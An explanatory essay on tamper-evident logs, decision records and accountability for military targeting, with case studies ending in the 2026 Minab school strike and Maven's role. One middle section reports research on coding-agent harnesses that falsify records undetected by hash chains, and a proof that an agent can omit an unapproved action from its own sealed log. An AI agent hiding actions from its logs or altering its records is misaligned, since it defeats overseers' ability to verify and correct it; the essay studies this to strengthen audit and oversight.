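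Photographs can be signed as well. C2PA, an open standard from a coalition of technology and media companies, attaches a signed statement to an image or video. The statement includes a hash of the content and can record which device made it and how it was later edited. For the Building 14 picture, the statement could show that it came from a particular camera and that someone had cropped it. It could not establish what the crates in the picture contained, and the signature would still verify if they held medical supplies. An image without a statement isn't necessarily fake, since ordinary software can remove the statement.

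### Entries that were false or missing from the start

A tamper-evident log has the same limitations as a lineage graph. It would preserve an informant's lie unchanged, and its hashes would not show that the clinic note was missing.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested this with AI agents that write software. In these agents, a program called a harness passes messages between the language model and its tools and records what happened. The researchers added a hash chain to one harness and then made it keep false records. In 14 runs the harness left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never wrote. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

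Records can have gaps without any sabotage. In 19 of 28 runs with one model, SWE-agent, a widely used harness, rejected action requests from the model because of their format. It recorded neither the requests nor the rejections, yet the records looked complete.

Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 records and had three people read every copy. By majority vote, the readers flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the untouched ones. The researchers' own software also kept a second record outside the harness. Comparing the two records caught 64 of 66 alterations in one set of runs, with no false alarms on 84 clean records. The agents were writing code in a laboratory, so these rates may not apply to targeting, but the method of comparing records doesn't depend on the agents' task. Dai and colleagues also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider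 could check without trusting the framework itself.

Zhao gives a short proof that sealing an agent's log can't show whether a person approved everything the agent did. The proof compares two histories of the same month. In the first, a person approved every action. In the second, the agent took one more action without approval and left it out of its log. The log, its signatures and its hashes are identical in both histories, so nobody who reads only that log can tell which one happened. One well-documented unapproved action can disprove the claim that a person approved every action, but supporting the claim requires a record written by someone other than the agent. Without such a record, Zhao argues, the auditor should report that the claim is undecidable and name the missing record.

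Several systems could act as second writers for Building 14. The image server could log which picture it sent to the classifier, and the partner agency could keep its own copy of its report. The system that holds the clinic note could log every search it receives. Comparing that log with the nomination would show whether the targeting software never searched there or searched and left out the result, which are quite different failures to investigate. These records would be most convincing if a different organisation ran each system, because one administrator with access to all of them could alter them to match.

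Published rules for AI logging don't yet require this. From December 2027 at the earliest, Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to allow automatic logging, but the act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes. Zhao points out that the article also doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim. A September 2026 draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, does require tamper-evident audit records for AI agents. Its minimum fields include the action requested but not details such as an email's recipient. A targeting log with only those fields could show that someone approved a strike but not which building it was on.

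### Who could hold the hash of a secret file

A keeper can also maintain two logs. One version of Building 14's log might include the clinic note and the other leave it out, and each would pass every internal check. Bindschaedler and colleagues tried four kinds of tampering on logs of 10,000 invented events, at ten positions each:

| Tampering | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle tree | Same, with roots lodged outside |
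|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an entry | 90% detected | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swap entries | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Keep a second version | 0% | 0% | 100% |

This is closer to a demonstration than a measurement, because most of the results follow from the mathematics. The missed 10% was the last entry in the log, which has no later entry to expose a change. In a nomination's log, that entry may well be the approval.

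Giving the root to outsiders only helps if they compare what they receive. Crosby and Wallach propose that auditors exchange the roots they have been given, or that the log's keeper publish each root so that everyone gets the same one. If a command sent one root to an inspector and a different one to an ally, neither would notice until they compared the two short strings of characters.

The witness doesn't need permission to read the file, since a hash reveals almost nothing about it. But whoever later checks the file against the hash does need to see it. Few outside bodies are well placed to do both jobs:

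- An **inspector general** can have the clearances and the authority to open files, but works inside the same government department as the command.
- A **court** is more independent and used to holding sealed evidence. It normally gets involved only once there is a case, by which time a dishonest keeper could already have rewritten the log.
- A **legislature** could receive a hash every day and later demand the file, although members of the governing party might not want to press the matter.
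- An **ally** is outside the national chain of command, so nobody there can order it to delete a hash. It may not be allowed to see the whole file, though, and if its own agency passed on the informant's story, it has something to hide too.

Lodging the same hash with all four would take almost no effort, and the keeper could then forge the record only if all four cooperated. In Haber and Stornetta's second scheme, the hash determines which members of a large group must sign it, so a forger can't choose accomplices. A large alliance might do something similar among its commands.

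Gubrud and Altmann (2013) apply this to military records in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, an arms control proposal for showing that a human ordered each attack by a remotely operated weapon. The state would keep the full record, including what the operator saw, the commands, and a video of the operator's hands on the controls. A "glass box", a recorder with published hardware and software, would store only a hash and the time. A treaty organisation would collect these hashes during inspections. Anyone who stole them would get "only strings of gibberish". The organisation could later ask for the record of a suspicious attack.

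The proposed record covers the moments around the attack order, so for Building 14 it might preserve the words "four sources agree" but not the reports behind them. A command could extend the scheme by hashing the whole nomination file at approval. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, suggests that a trusted intermediary could hold the hashes even before a treaty exists, but writes that the scheme still needs development, testing and a systematic study of how states might cheat. His claim that hashing could ensure the information is "correct and complete" is too strong, because a hash can show that the state handed over what it recorded, but not that it recorded enough.

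A command could cheat without breaking the hash. It could lodge hashes of several versions of a file and later produce the most flattering one, unless the rules allowed only one numbered hash per approval. It could also wait to lodge a hash until it knew how the strike had gone. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that someone would have to watch for hashes lodged late. Cost would not justify a delay, since they estimate that lodging hashes for 100,000 events on a public blockchain, in batches of 100, would cost $2.30.

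The hashes can also leak information. If an entry says only "approved" or "rejected", an outsider can hash both words and see which one matches. Adding a long random number to each entry before hashing prevents this. The outsider could still count the hashes, and a sudden rise might reveal that an operation was about to begin. Sending one root at a fixed time each day would hide the count but leave that day's entries unprotected until then.

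The command can also refuse to hand over the file, as governments sometimes do with investigation reports, or say that the file is lost. In Haber and Stornetta's scheme, anyone who can't produce the original document loses the benefit of the stamp. This gives an inventor, who needs the document to win a dispute, a strong reason to keep it. After a strike on a clinic, a command might be better off without the file, so the rules would have to count a missing file against the command.

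## Reconstructing the evidence after civilians are killed

Even if a command hands over an unaltered file, investigators may not be able to tell what it contained when the reviewer approved the strike. Staff correct entries, new reports arrive and suppliers update their models. To reconstruct the decision about Building 14, an investigator would need:

- the evidence in the nomination at the moment of approval, with the date and grade of each item
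- the reviewer's screen, and a note of what the reviewer opened
- the version of each model, its input and its exact output
- any warnings the software gave, who dismissed them and why
- the names of the people who nominated, checked and approved the target

A copy saved at approval could preserve most of this. Without one, investigators have to work backwards from the dates in the database, and one date per entry is not enough to do that.

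### Two dates for every fact

Suppose Building 14 became a clinic in March, and an analyst wrote a note about it in June. The commander approved the strike on 10 September. Someone copied the note into the targeting system on 12 September.

If the targeting system stores only the date a fact became true, the entry will read "clinic since March". An investigator would think the reviewer had approved an attack on a building the file already listed as a clinic. If the system stores only the date the entry arrived, the entry will read "clinic, entered 12 September". The investigator might then think the building changed use after the strike.

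Database designers solve this with two-time records, also called bitemporal records. Each row has one set of dates for when the fact held in the world and another for when the database contained it. Nobody overwrites a row. On 12 September, the software would close the old row and add two new ones:

| Function | True in the world | In the targeting system |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons store | From nine years ago, no end date | Until 12 September |
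| Weapons store | From nine years ago until March | From 12 September |
| Clinic | From March | From 12 September |

An investigator would look only at rows that were in the system on 10 September to find out what the reviewer could have seen that day. The only such row lists a weapons store. The investigator would then use the rows in the system now, which list a clinic, to find out what the building actually was on that date.

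These dates cover only the targeting system. The system that held the analyst's note would have its own entry date in June. The investigator would need the entry dates from both systems to show that the organisation had the information three months before the strike but the reviewer did not. The accuracy of the "true in the world" dates also depends on their source, and the analyst could be wrong about March.

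### Recording the whole decision

In *Decision Provenance*, Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2018) extend data lineage to cover decisions. They propose keeping records of a decision's inputs, the decision itself and its effects, across all the systems and organisations involved. They point out that people usually lose sight of data once it crosses between organisations, as happened when the informant's story reached the partner agency. Software could also use these records while it runs, for example to reject data past an expiry date. A command has some reason to keep such records, because they could clear staff who acted properly on the information they had.

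Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, borrow from English administrative law, under which courts review how public bodies reach decisions. They call a process reviewable if its records allow such a review, and they want records of commissioning a system, building its model, using it and investigating it. For Building 14, these records might cover why the command bought the classifier and how it trained reviewers to use it.

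They also insist on recording what actually happens, because daily practice often differs from the written procedure. Partial records can mislead too. If Building 14's file had detailed classifier logs but nothing about who searched for civilian use, an investigator might blame the classifier. But recording everything could leave investigators with too much to sift through.

In *Outlining Traceability* (2021), Kroll calls for an account of why a system exists and how people built it, as well as how it worked. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies this idea to failure investigations and notes that software tools save every version of the code automatically, but the reasons for changing a system's goals often end up in scattered documents, if they are recorded at all. For example, an investigator might easily discover that someone had lowered the score needed to nominate a building, but not who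 wanted more nominations.

### An exact test for a decision record

Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, proposes a test for the record of a single decision. A record is sufficient if it meets two conditions:

1. With nothing but the record and its cited sources, a reader can work out why the decision gave something a certain status, tell what people may rely on that status for, re-derive the decision (or find out exactly what prevents this), and challenge it.
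2. What the record states about the decision is true.

Brandes derives ten questions from this test. A sufficient record for Building 14 would have to answer all of them:

| Question | Possible answer for Building 14 |
|---|---|
| Who claimed what? | A named analyst claimed that it is a weapons store |
| Why was the matter unsettled? | The recent human reporting comes from one informant |
| What material did the decision rest on? | Four items, two of them from that informant |
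| Who or what decided? | The commander |
| Which rule applied, and how? | The command's validation standard, with reasons why the evidence met it |
| What status resulted, and what are its limits? | Approved for attack until a stated date |
| What does the status not establish? | That anyone has searched for civilian use |
| What must stay true for the status to hold? | The building has no protected use |
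| Can anyone re-derive the decision? | The classifier's output, yes; the commander's judgment, no |
| How can people challenge it? | Contact a named officer who can suspend the strike |

A sufficient record can document a bad decision, and it should help a reader find the mistake. In one of Brandes's invented cases, software applies a rule to a change that the rule does not cover. The record is truthful, so a reader who reapplies the rule gets a different answer.

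Software can check that every field in a record is filled in, but not whether the entries are true. Brandes rewrote a record to turn a split vote into a unanimous one, and the altered record passed all four of his automatic checks. The timing check flags records that staff create more than 24 hours after the decision, but it relies on the dates in the record.

Brandes has not tested whether people investigate better with such records, but he examined 25 real statements in which online platforms explained why they had restricted content or accounts. In 18 of them, no free-text field explained why the item broke the rule. The count is approximate because a language model coded the statements, with Brandes checking its work. One platform had filled the compulsory box for facts with "VIDE", the French word for "empty". People could easily fill a compulsory "reason for approval" box in targeting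 software with similar entries.

Record-keeping can also change what people write. Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners by Chappidi and colleagues, in which some said colleagues had falsified records or adjusted their timing and content. In one account, staff changed records in bulk before an audit and changed them back afterwards.

### Belgrade, Kunduz and Kabul

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, a US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The Los Angeles Times (1999) reported that the attack killed three Chinese journalists and that the intended target, a Yugoslav military supply headquarters, was the only one in the campaign that the CIA had selected.

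In the *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999), CIA director George Tenet explained the mistake to Congress. An intelligence officer had the street address of the intended target, a headquarters, but not its coordinates. The officer estimated the location using three maps and a land navigation technique that is too imprecise for bombing, and picked a building about 300 metres from the headquarters, which was the embassy. CIA staff reviewed the target nomination at three meetings, but no one asked how the officer had located it, and the file contained no warning about the method. Later reviewers assumed the location was accurate.

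Their database check could not have exposed the error because it compared the coordinates on the target sheet with coordinates that an analyst had entered for the same target, so the two matched. A separate search for sensitive sites nearby found nothing because every database still had the embassy at its old address, four miles away. Like Building 14's clinic note, the correct address was in the organisation's files but not where the reviewers looked. Investigators later found it in a 1997 report, but nobody had entered it into a database because the report was mainly about something else.

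Investigators could establish all of that from documents, but also had to ask people what they had known and said. Some CIA employees knew where the embassy was, but nobody had consulted them. Another intelligence officer, who came across the nomination by chance, remembered that the supply headquarters was a block away from the marked building. He phoned the task force in Naples three days before the bombing and again on the day of the strike, when the aircraft was already on its way. The officers in Europe understood him to mean that the building was still a legitimate target, and Tenet told Congress that "recollections differ" about what was said. A written challenge attached to the nomination would have settled that question and might have reached someone who could stop the strike.

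The official explanation also changed during the investigation. At the U.S. Department of Defense's *May 10 Background Briefing on China Embassy Bombing*, officials emphasised an outdated 1997 map. By July, Tenet thought the map had received too much attention, and he put the flawed location method first among the failures.

On 3 October 2015, a US gunship attacked a Doctors Without Borders (MSF) hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The hospital was on the US no-strike list, but the crew had taken off at short notice without loading the list into the aircraft's systems, the Press Herald reported. *'Fog of War' Led to Deadly Kunduz Hospital Strike* (2016) adds that the gunship left 69 minutes early and that a communications system failed on the way, which cut the crew off from updates. *Centcom Commander* (Garamone, 2016) reports that the military disciplined 16 service members.

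Even a perfect two-time record of the headquarters' list would have misled an investigator about what the crew could see, because it would have shown the hospital as protected at the moment of the attack. The investigator would also need a record of what data the aircraft had received. The military has since required crews to load such data before take-off.

The Intercept (2016) reported that investigators interviewed more than 65 witnesses and found that the crew believed they were attacking a building about 400 metres away. The timing is still in dispute. According to the military, the attack began at about 2:08 a.m., Doctors Without Borders (MSF) started calling US officials at 2:19, and a commander halted the attack at 2:38 (Red River Radio, 2016). MSF maintains that it lasted more than an hour. MSF received only a two-hour verbal briefing before the military published its report, and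 the public version withholds the names of the people whose conduct it examined (Doctors Without Borders, 2016).

A US drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 killed Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation, and nine of his relatives, seven of them children. Operators had followed his car for about eight hours because they suspected it carried a bomb. The drone video showed people loading containers into the car but not what was in them. The New York Times interviewed Ahmadi's colleagues and obtained security camera footage from his office, which showed him filling containers with water. The Pentagon had defended the strike, but it admitted a mistake a week after the Times published its findings.

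The Air Force's inspector general later reviewed the drone video and found that a child was visible about two minutes before the missile launch, though a viewer had to be looking for it. An investigator who knows the outcome sees more in a recording than an operator did at the time, so the video doesn't establish what anyone noticed on the screen.

### Assessments that rely on the military's own files

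Most strikes get much less scrutiny than these three. In 2021, the New York Times reported on more than 1,300 confidential US assessments of possible civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria. None recorded a finding of wrongdoing or disciplinary action, and investigators had rarely visited the site or interviewed survivors. An assessment based only on the original video and intelligence is likely to miss whatever the original reviewers missed. Investigators who reread only Building 14's nomination would find four items that all supported the strike.

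At Congress's request, the research organisation RAND examined how the US military assessed, investigated and responded to reports of civilian harm. Its 2022 study, *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures*, found considerable weaknesses in this process and concluded that the military's standard for accepting a report as credible was higher in practice than officials claimed.

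After a strike near El Buur, Somalia, on 1 April 2018, US Africa Command announced that it had killed five "terrorists" and no civilians. A year later it admitted that the dead included a woman and a child, The Intercept (2019) reported. The internal investigation, which The Intercept (2023) published, found that the strike had followed standard procedures. Even if that finding is accurate, it does not explain why the procedures failed to protect the woman and child. The Nation's *The US Military Ignores and Neglects the Civilian Victims* reports that their relatives had never seen the investigation.

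Residents near Jamaame reported deaths after US strikes in November 2025. Africa Command confirmed the strikes but concluded that the evidence did not show they had more likely than not killed the 10 to 12 civilians in the reports. Ground fighting in the area makes the cause of each death hard to establish. But the command did not disclose whether it had interviewed any witnesses, according to UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link Jamaame civilian deaths to US strikes*. Outsiders can't tell whether it looked for evidence and found too little or never collected it.

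The Pentagon's main rules on these assessments are in Instruction 3000.17, which it issued in December 2023. The instruction directs commands to document reports of civilian harm and their assessments of those reports. In 2025, the Pentagon moved to close the offices it had set up to support this work, which put the instruction's future in doubt. Even if commands follow the instruction fully, an assessment file will explain a case like Building 14 only if it includes the nomination as the reviewer saw it.

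### Strikes that may have used AI

During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria, US forces attacked a vehicle carrying three men. Two died and the third, Barakat, lost an arm. He told the US broadcaster NPR that they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm and never released the results of a second review.

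Maven's role became public only in 2026, in Katrina Manson's book on the project. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) recounts from the book that Maven's software detected a vehicle that people had missed, and that the ground commander then called in the attack. This sequence does not show that the detection caused the decision or that the software labelled the men as fighters. An investigator would need to know what the software displayed, who saw it and what else the commander considered.

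The record may not even show whether anyone used AI. In February 2024, US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. That month, Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, said Maven's algorithms had helped identify targets. The military later acknowledged that it had unintentionally killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, in Iraq.

Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a joint investigation with The Independent, examined whether AI had contributed to the civilian's death. A military spokesperson first said that an internal investigation had found no indication of AI in the targeting process, then added that there was "no way of knowing" whether the strike was one of the 85 Moore had described.

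Both answers could be true if the investigation's file has no field for the software behind a target, and "no indication" would then mean very little. Airwars, which records civilian casualties, has reviewed hundreds of US assessments and reports that they have not examined the technology used to choose targets. The same gap could affect the Pentagon's inquiry into the Minab school strike.

A partial solution may already exist. Vice Admiral Whitworth, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said his agency had created a standard disclosure for AI-generated intelligence products. If commands saved this disclosure with each target nomination, an investigator could at least identify the strikes that relied on those products.

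Outsiders have even less evidence for measuring AI's overall effect, because the number of strikes that Maven assisted is classified. Shabibi therefore looked at Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017. He found that civilian harm increased afterward, and he found no evidence that the software had reduced it. But the US had also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia earlier in 2017, so comparing harm before and after Maven arrived cannot separate the software's effect from that of the new rules. The casualty figures are also uncertain. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that US actions there have killed between 91 and 167 civilians since 2007.

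Suppose civilians died in 10 of 100 strikes before the software arrived and in 20 of 100 afterwards, and that 30 of the later strikes used it. If nobody knows which 30, the software could have been involved in none of the 20 strikes with civilian deaths or in all of them. The share of AI-assisted strikes that killed civilians could then be anywhere from 0% to 67%.

The military could narrow this range without identifying individual strikes by publishing how many strikes used AI and how many of those harmed civilians. Researchers would still have to account for the possibility that commanders use the software on harder targets, or in crowded places where any strike is more dangerous.

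## The Minab school strike as a test of target records

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. A US intelligence analyst had reportedly noticed years earlier that the site had changed, but recorded this in a tool that was not linked to the target database. The clinic note for Building 14 also has no link to the target database. The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so much of what is known comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

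The attack came at around 10:45 a.m., according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Ynet's *Outdated intel likely led US to carry out deadly strike* notes that it was a Saturday, the start of the Iranian school week, and the building was full. Just Security, a website on law and security policy, describes three hits. After the first, the principal reportedly moved pupils to a prayer room and called their parents to collect them, but the second missile hit that room.

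Reported death tolls differ. Iranian state media reported at least 168 children and 14 teachers dead, according to CNN's account in KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*. But in November, Tehran Times' *Minab hosts Women's Day rally commemorating Shajareh Tayyebeh School victims* gave 168 as the authorities' final count of everyone killed. The Spanish news agency EFE, in ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026), listed 156 dead: 120 pupils, 26 school staff, nine parents and a worker from a nearby clinic. Amnesty International also counted 156 dead, including 120 children, according to Straight Arrow News. The number of children is probably close to 120. State media may have mistaken the total for the number of children, though that is a guess.

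There is less doubt about who fired the missiles. The New York Times reported on 11 March that a preliminary US military inquiry had found the United States responsible (cited in Human Rights Watch, 2026). ABC Color reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, linked the impact to a US attack in testimony to the House of Representatives in May, and that a UN mission found reasonable grounds in September to attribute the strike to the United States. The US government has not formally accepted responsibility.

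### How a school stayed on file as a naval facility

The school stands on land that once belonged to a naval unit of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC). US target records still listed the site as an IRGC facility when the war began. CNN and Bloomberg have each traced the changes there through satellite images. Bloomberg also reported how analysts dealt with them, in articles that appear in Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* and, in summary, in NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*. Together they give this sequence:

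| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2013 | Images show the school and the base in one compound |
| 2016 | A fence separates them, and the school has its own entrance |
| 2017 | The separating walls and entrances appear complete |
| 2018 | An image shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings |
| 2019 | An analyst remarks on the changes in a separate intelligence tool |
| Following years | Staff review the building several more times, but nobody updates the target database |
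| December 2025 | An image shows dozens of people in the courtyard, apparently playing |

Reports about the age of the evidence are hard to reconcile. The New York Times reported that targeting officials used seven-year-old imagery that did not show the school, but an image from 2019 should have shown the walls, which were complete by 2017. According to Aydogan (2026), CNN's sources said that much of the intelligence, including data on the base, was more than ten years old. That would better explain the missing walls. Alternatively, staff may have had a newer image but kept the old description. Separate dates for the image and the description of the building's function would settle this.

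The wording of the 2019 remark also matters, because a report that the building was now a school should have stopped anyone who read it, whereas a comment about changes could easily wait. Bloomberg's sources said the analyst commented on changes at the site. The New York Times had reported that an analyst thought the building looked like a school and told one other person. Whatever its wording, the remark did not reach military commanders.

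The later reviews are harder to explain than the missed remark. Kaine (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target". Staff may have looked at new images and failed to notice the school, or they may have reread the old entry and confirmed it. Confirming an entry by rereading it can do harm because it gives an old claim a recent date. A review should reset the date on a building's function only if the reviewer records what new evidence they examined.

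### Two databases and a remark outside both

The official target database, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), dates from the 1980s and often depends on people typing in updates. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found that it had "long-standing deficiencies" and could not meet current needs. The Pentagon plans to replace it with the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS), which automates more of the work. Both are now in use, but MARS is years behind schedule. Pentagon targeting doctrine revised in April 2026, which Bloomberg reviewed, still treats MIDB as the authoritative source.

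The analyst's remark reached neither database. People familiar with the systems told Bloomberg that at least two of those in which analysts comment on images have historically had no connection to the authoritative database. The revised doctrine calls for commands to share target data instead of relying on local databases, but also states that no single system for doing so exists.

MIDB also holds the national no-strike lists, so checking the Minab entry against those lists could have repeated an existing mistake, as the CIA's database check did before the Belgrade embassy bombing.

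Replacing MIDB would not by itself fix the old entries. Straight Arrow News names both MIDB and MARS as sources of the outdated intelligence. The backlog was already known. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that in the mid-2010s, some US target data on Syria was 10 or 20 years old, and staff worked double shifts to update it by hand. A similar effort began in 2017 for several thousand outdated targets in North Korea, and it took more than a year to cover the critical ones.

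A link between the analyst's tool and the target database might have prevented the strike. A lineage graph would have left out the remark, like Building 14's clinic note, so the software would have had to show any remark about a building beside every target at the same coordinates. It would also have had to keep the remark open until a named person answered it, because later reviewers might otherwise have read it and done nothing. Kaine asked Hegseth what formal procedures exist for analysts to report such concerns and for staff to review a target afterwards.

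### The warnings that commanders bypassed

In July 2026, CNN reported that the Pentagon's target-development platform had built-in alerts about the need to recheck old intelligence, citing three people, Aydogan writes. Senior commanders approved the strikes anyway, including the one that hit the school. Cohen writes in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that two of the sources gave "expediency" as the reason, as commanders hurried to supply targets for the start of the war.

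Besides displaying a message, the platform apparently required a senior officer to approve a flagged site before it could be added to the strike list, according to a Bulgarian account of CNN's report, *Ударът по училище в Иран със стотици убити деца*. If so, the strike went ahead even though the military had both a flag for outdated records and a required human decision.

Analysts had started to update the records but ran out of time. They reportedly began with mobile targets and those that posed a greater threat, and left fixed sites until later. That order makes sense for finding a missile launcher, which may have moved since the last image. It is less suitable for protecting civilians, because the use of a fixed site can also change, such as when a building becomes a school.

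It is unclear how specific the warnings were. Common Dreams describes messages that the database of targets in Iran was badly out of date, while Straight Arrow News describes flags on some target records. A commander could dismiss a general message about hundreds of targets without thinking about any one building. The 2019 remark was about a single site, so combining the two could have produced a much better warning, stating that the intelligence was more than ten years old and that an analyst had reported changes at the site in 2019. The flag may have been easier to ignore because it wasn't linked to that remark.

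Recording who approved each override, and why, could also have helped. An officer would find it harder to write "expediency" beside one building in a city of about 76,000 people than to give it as the reason for approving a whole list. Investigators would at least know who had accepted the risk. None of the reports names the officers who bypassed the warnings or describes a written reason for doing so.

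CNN's account depends on three anonymous sources, and US officials neither confirmed nor denied it. If it is accurate, it also matters legally, because armed forces must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. An alert to recheck a target is evidence that staff knew verification was incomplete. NDTV reports that the UN investigation concluded that the United States had failed in its duty to verify and that the failure "went beyond negligence".

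### What staff expected Maven to catch

Bloomberg's September investigation described a different failure. Officials said some military personnel had expected Maven, the map-based system that combines their data feeds, to identify outdated or conflicting intelligence, and that some Central Command staff had relied too much on its AI. Nobody has established why personnel expected Maven to identify these problems.

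Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". It added that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government was mainly responsible for the quality of the data. They also said that users' ideas of what such tools do often differ from the contract.

Palantir may be right about the contract, but its 2023 brochure for Target Workbench gave some grounds for the expectation by advertising warnings about ageing intelligence. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* argues that platforms of this type can flag the age of data and prompt staff to check newer images. On this view, using old data would be a preventable failure to configure the system. However, Central Command's version may not have had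 these features.

CNN's and Bloomberg's accounts could both be true, although one describes warnings that commanders ignored and the other describes staff who wrongly assumed that the software would warn them. The alerts may have been in a different program from the one those staff used, or commanders may have dismissed them before the list reached later reviewers. Someone who received the list without the alerts could reasonably have assumed that the software had found no problems.

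Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reported in March that people had made the original error. The compound was probably on a target list that the US had compiled over decades, and the military's AI was mostly designed to find unknown or moving targets. Pentagon figures in a 2024 Bloomberg report also concern detection, putting Maven's accuracy at identifying objects at roughly 60%, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Air Force Times. Higher accuracy would not have helped at Minab, because recognising an object in a picture is a different task from noticing that a target record is old.

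The software may still have played a role, even if the error originated elsewhere. Officials told Bloomberg that staff entered the site into Maven with its old classification and that it emerged as a recommended target for the first day. The recommendation may have made the old entry look more credible without adding any evidence that the building was military.

Software that compares images for changes was also available, but Albergotti's sources said that reviewers would normally request it only after noticing an anomaly. It is unclear whether anyone requested it. A reviewer with only an old image would have had little reason to ask for a comparison, although such cases needed one most.

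A list showing which checks had been completed could have corrected reviewers' mistaken expectation that Maven had done the checking for them. For Minab, it might have shown that the intelligence had failed the age check and that no one had requested a comparison with newer images or run a search of public sources.

Palantir has since reportedly changed its software to "re-review underlying intelligence to identify factors that would disqualify a target". The new tools are also meant to flag inconsistencies that human reviewers missed. Some staff thought the software already did something close to this. The public description does not establish which databases the tools can search, how often they raise false alarms or whether a warning stops a target nomination. If the system that held the 2019 remark is still separate, the tools could still miss similar remarks recorded there.

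Searching public information might be enough to catch an error in a target record. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. Some targeting experts told Bloomberg that automated checks against sites such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for a person to examine, and the Pentagon has introduced an AI project along these lines. Public maps contain mistakes, and an adversary could plant false entries, so a match shouldn't be decisive on its own, but it would have been enough reason to check a recent image of Minab.

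### A thousand targets and fewer people to check them

US forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Staff had prepared many of the targets in advance, so the reviews were not done at that pace. But officials told Bloomberg that the order for a large opening assault had shortened the time for finalising the targets. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, citing The Washington Post, reports that staff also added hundreds of locations to potential target lists in the preceding weeks.

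At about 20 targets per batch, 1,000 targets make 50 batches. Under the deadlines in the Joint Chiefs' 2016 instruction, vetting the batches one after another would take 500 working days at the routine pace, or 100 at the expedited one. Agencies can work on several batches at once, and they had presumably vetted many of these targets before, but it would still be hard to recheck the whole list in a few weeks.

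The revised doctrine still calls vetting an "optional process". Officials who vet a target would look at new imagery and any disagreement about what the target is, so vetting was the step most likely to bring up the 2019 remark. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg it would be "unthinkable" to skip vetting for attacks planned for a campaign's opening day. Bloomberg also reported that Central Command did vet targets before the war. If the school was among them, the agencies' voting records should show who agreed that it was a naval facility and what they looked at. If it was not, the file should show who decided to leave it out.

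Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit planned targets was harder to justify than rushing to hit targets found during combat, especially when the United States had chosen when to start the operation.

The Pentagon also had fewer specialists in preventing civilian harm. It once had around 200 people assigned to this work. The administration cut about 90% of them, and Central Command's team fell from ten people to one, Straight Arrow News reports, citing ProPublica. Officials later refilled a handful of the positions to help with the Iran campaign. No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the Minab site before the strike, officials told Bloomberg, and the rules did not require such a review.

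The old team might have caught the mistake. Its ten people would have had about 100 targets each, too many to study every site closely, but they could have started with flagged buildings near homes. It seems plausible that someone would have looked at a recent image of the school, though nobody can show this, and an Associated Press analysis found that the school had civilian features visible from the air. Even with a well-linked database, someone must have time to read the records it returns.

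### An investigation that remains unpublished

In March, the military opened a formal investigation that was to include interviews with everyone involved, from planners to those who carried out the strike, according to Michigan Public (2026). Cooper appointed an Air Force general from outside Central Command to lead it. The general submitted the findings in April, but Central Command kept them under review.

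CNN's sources said that the military had held back another standard source of evidence. After a notable strike, a battle damage assessment usually has three stages. Staff completed the first two within a week and found that the United States had hit the school. As of early July, nobody had ordered the third, in which analysts review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. A US official told Cohen that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage and that the two could not run at the same time. One of CNN's sources disagreed.

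The sources said Central Command also let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned from interviews, while US commanders were still launching strikes against Iran. If so, commanders outside that group could not use findings that might have helped them avoid a similar mistake. The US official attributed the delay to the need for further examination, because the failures went back years and involved many steps.

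In July, lawmakers pressed the Pentagon to release the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Bloomberg's sources said that Pentagon officials intended to hold the report until after the 3 November midterm elections at the earliest (The Straits Times, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*). On 27 November, EFE reported that the Pentagon had still not released its conclusions.

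Congress has not yet passed a law to force their release. The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill would require the Pentagon to send the committee the final report within 30 days of completing it. The Senate's draft also calls for the release of this and other civilian-harm investigations. Negotiators were still working on a final bill on 2 December, according to Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*.

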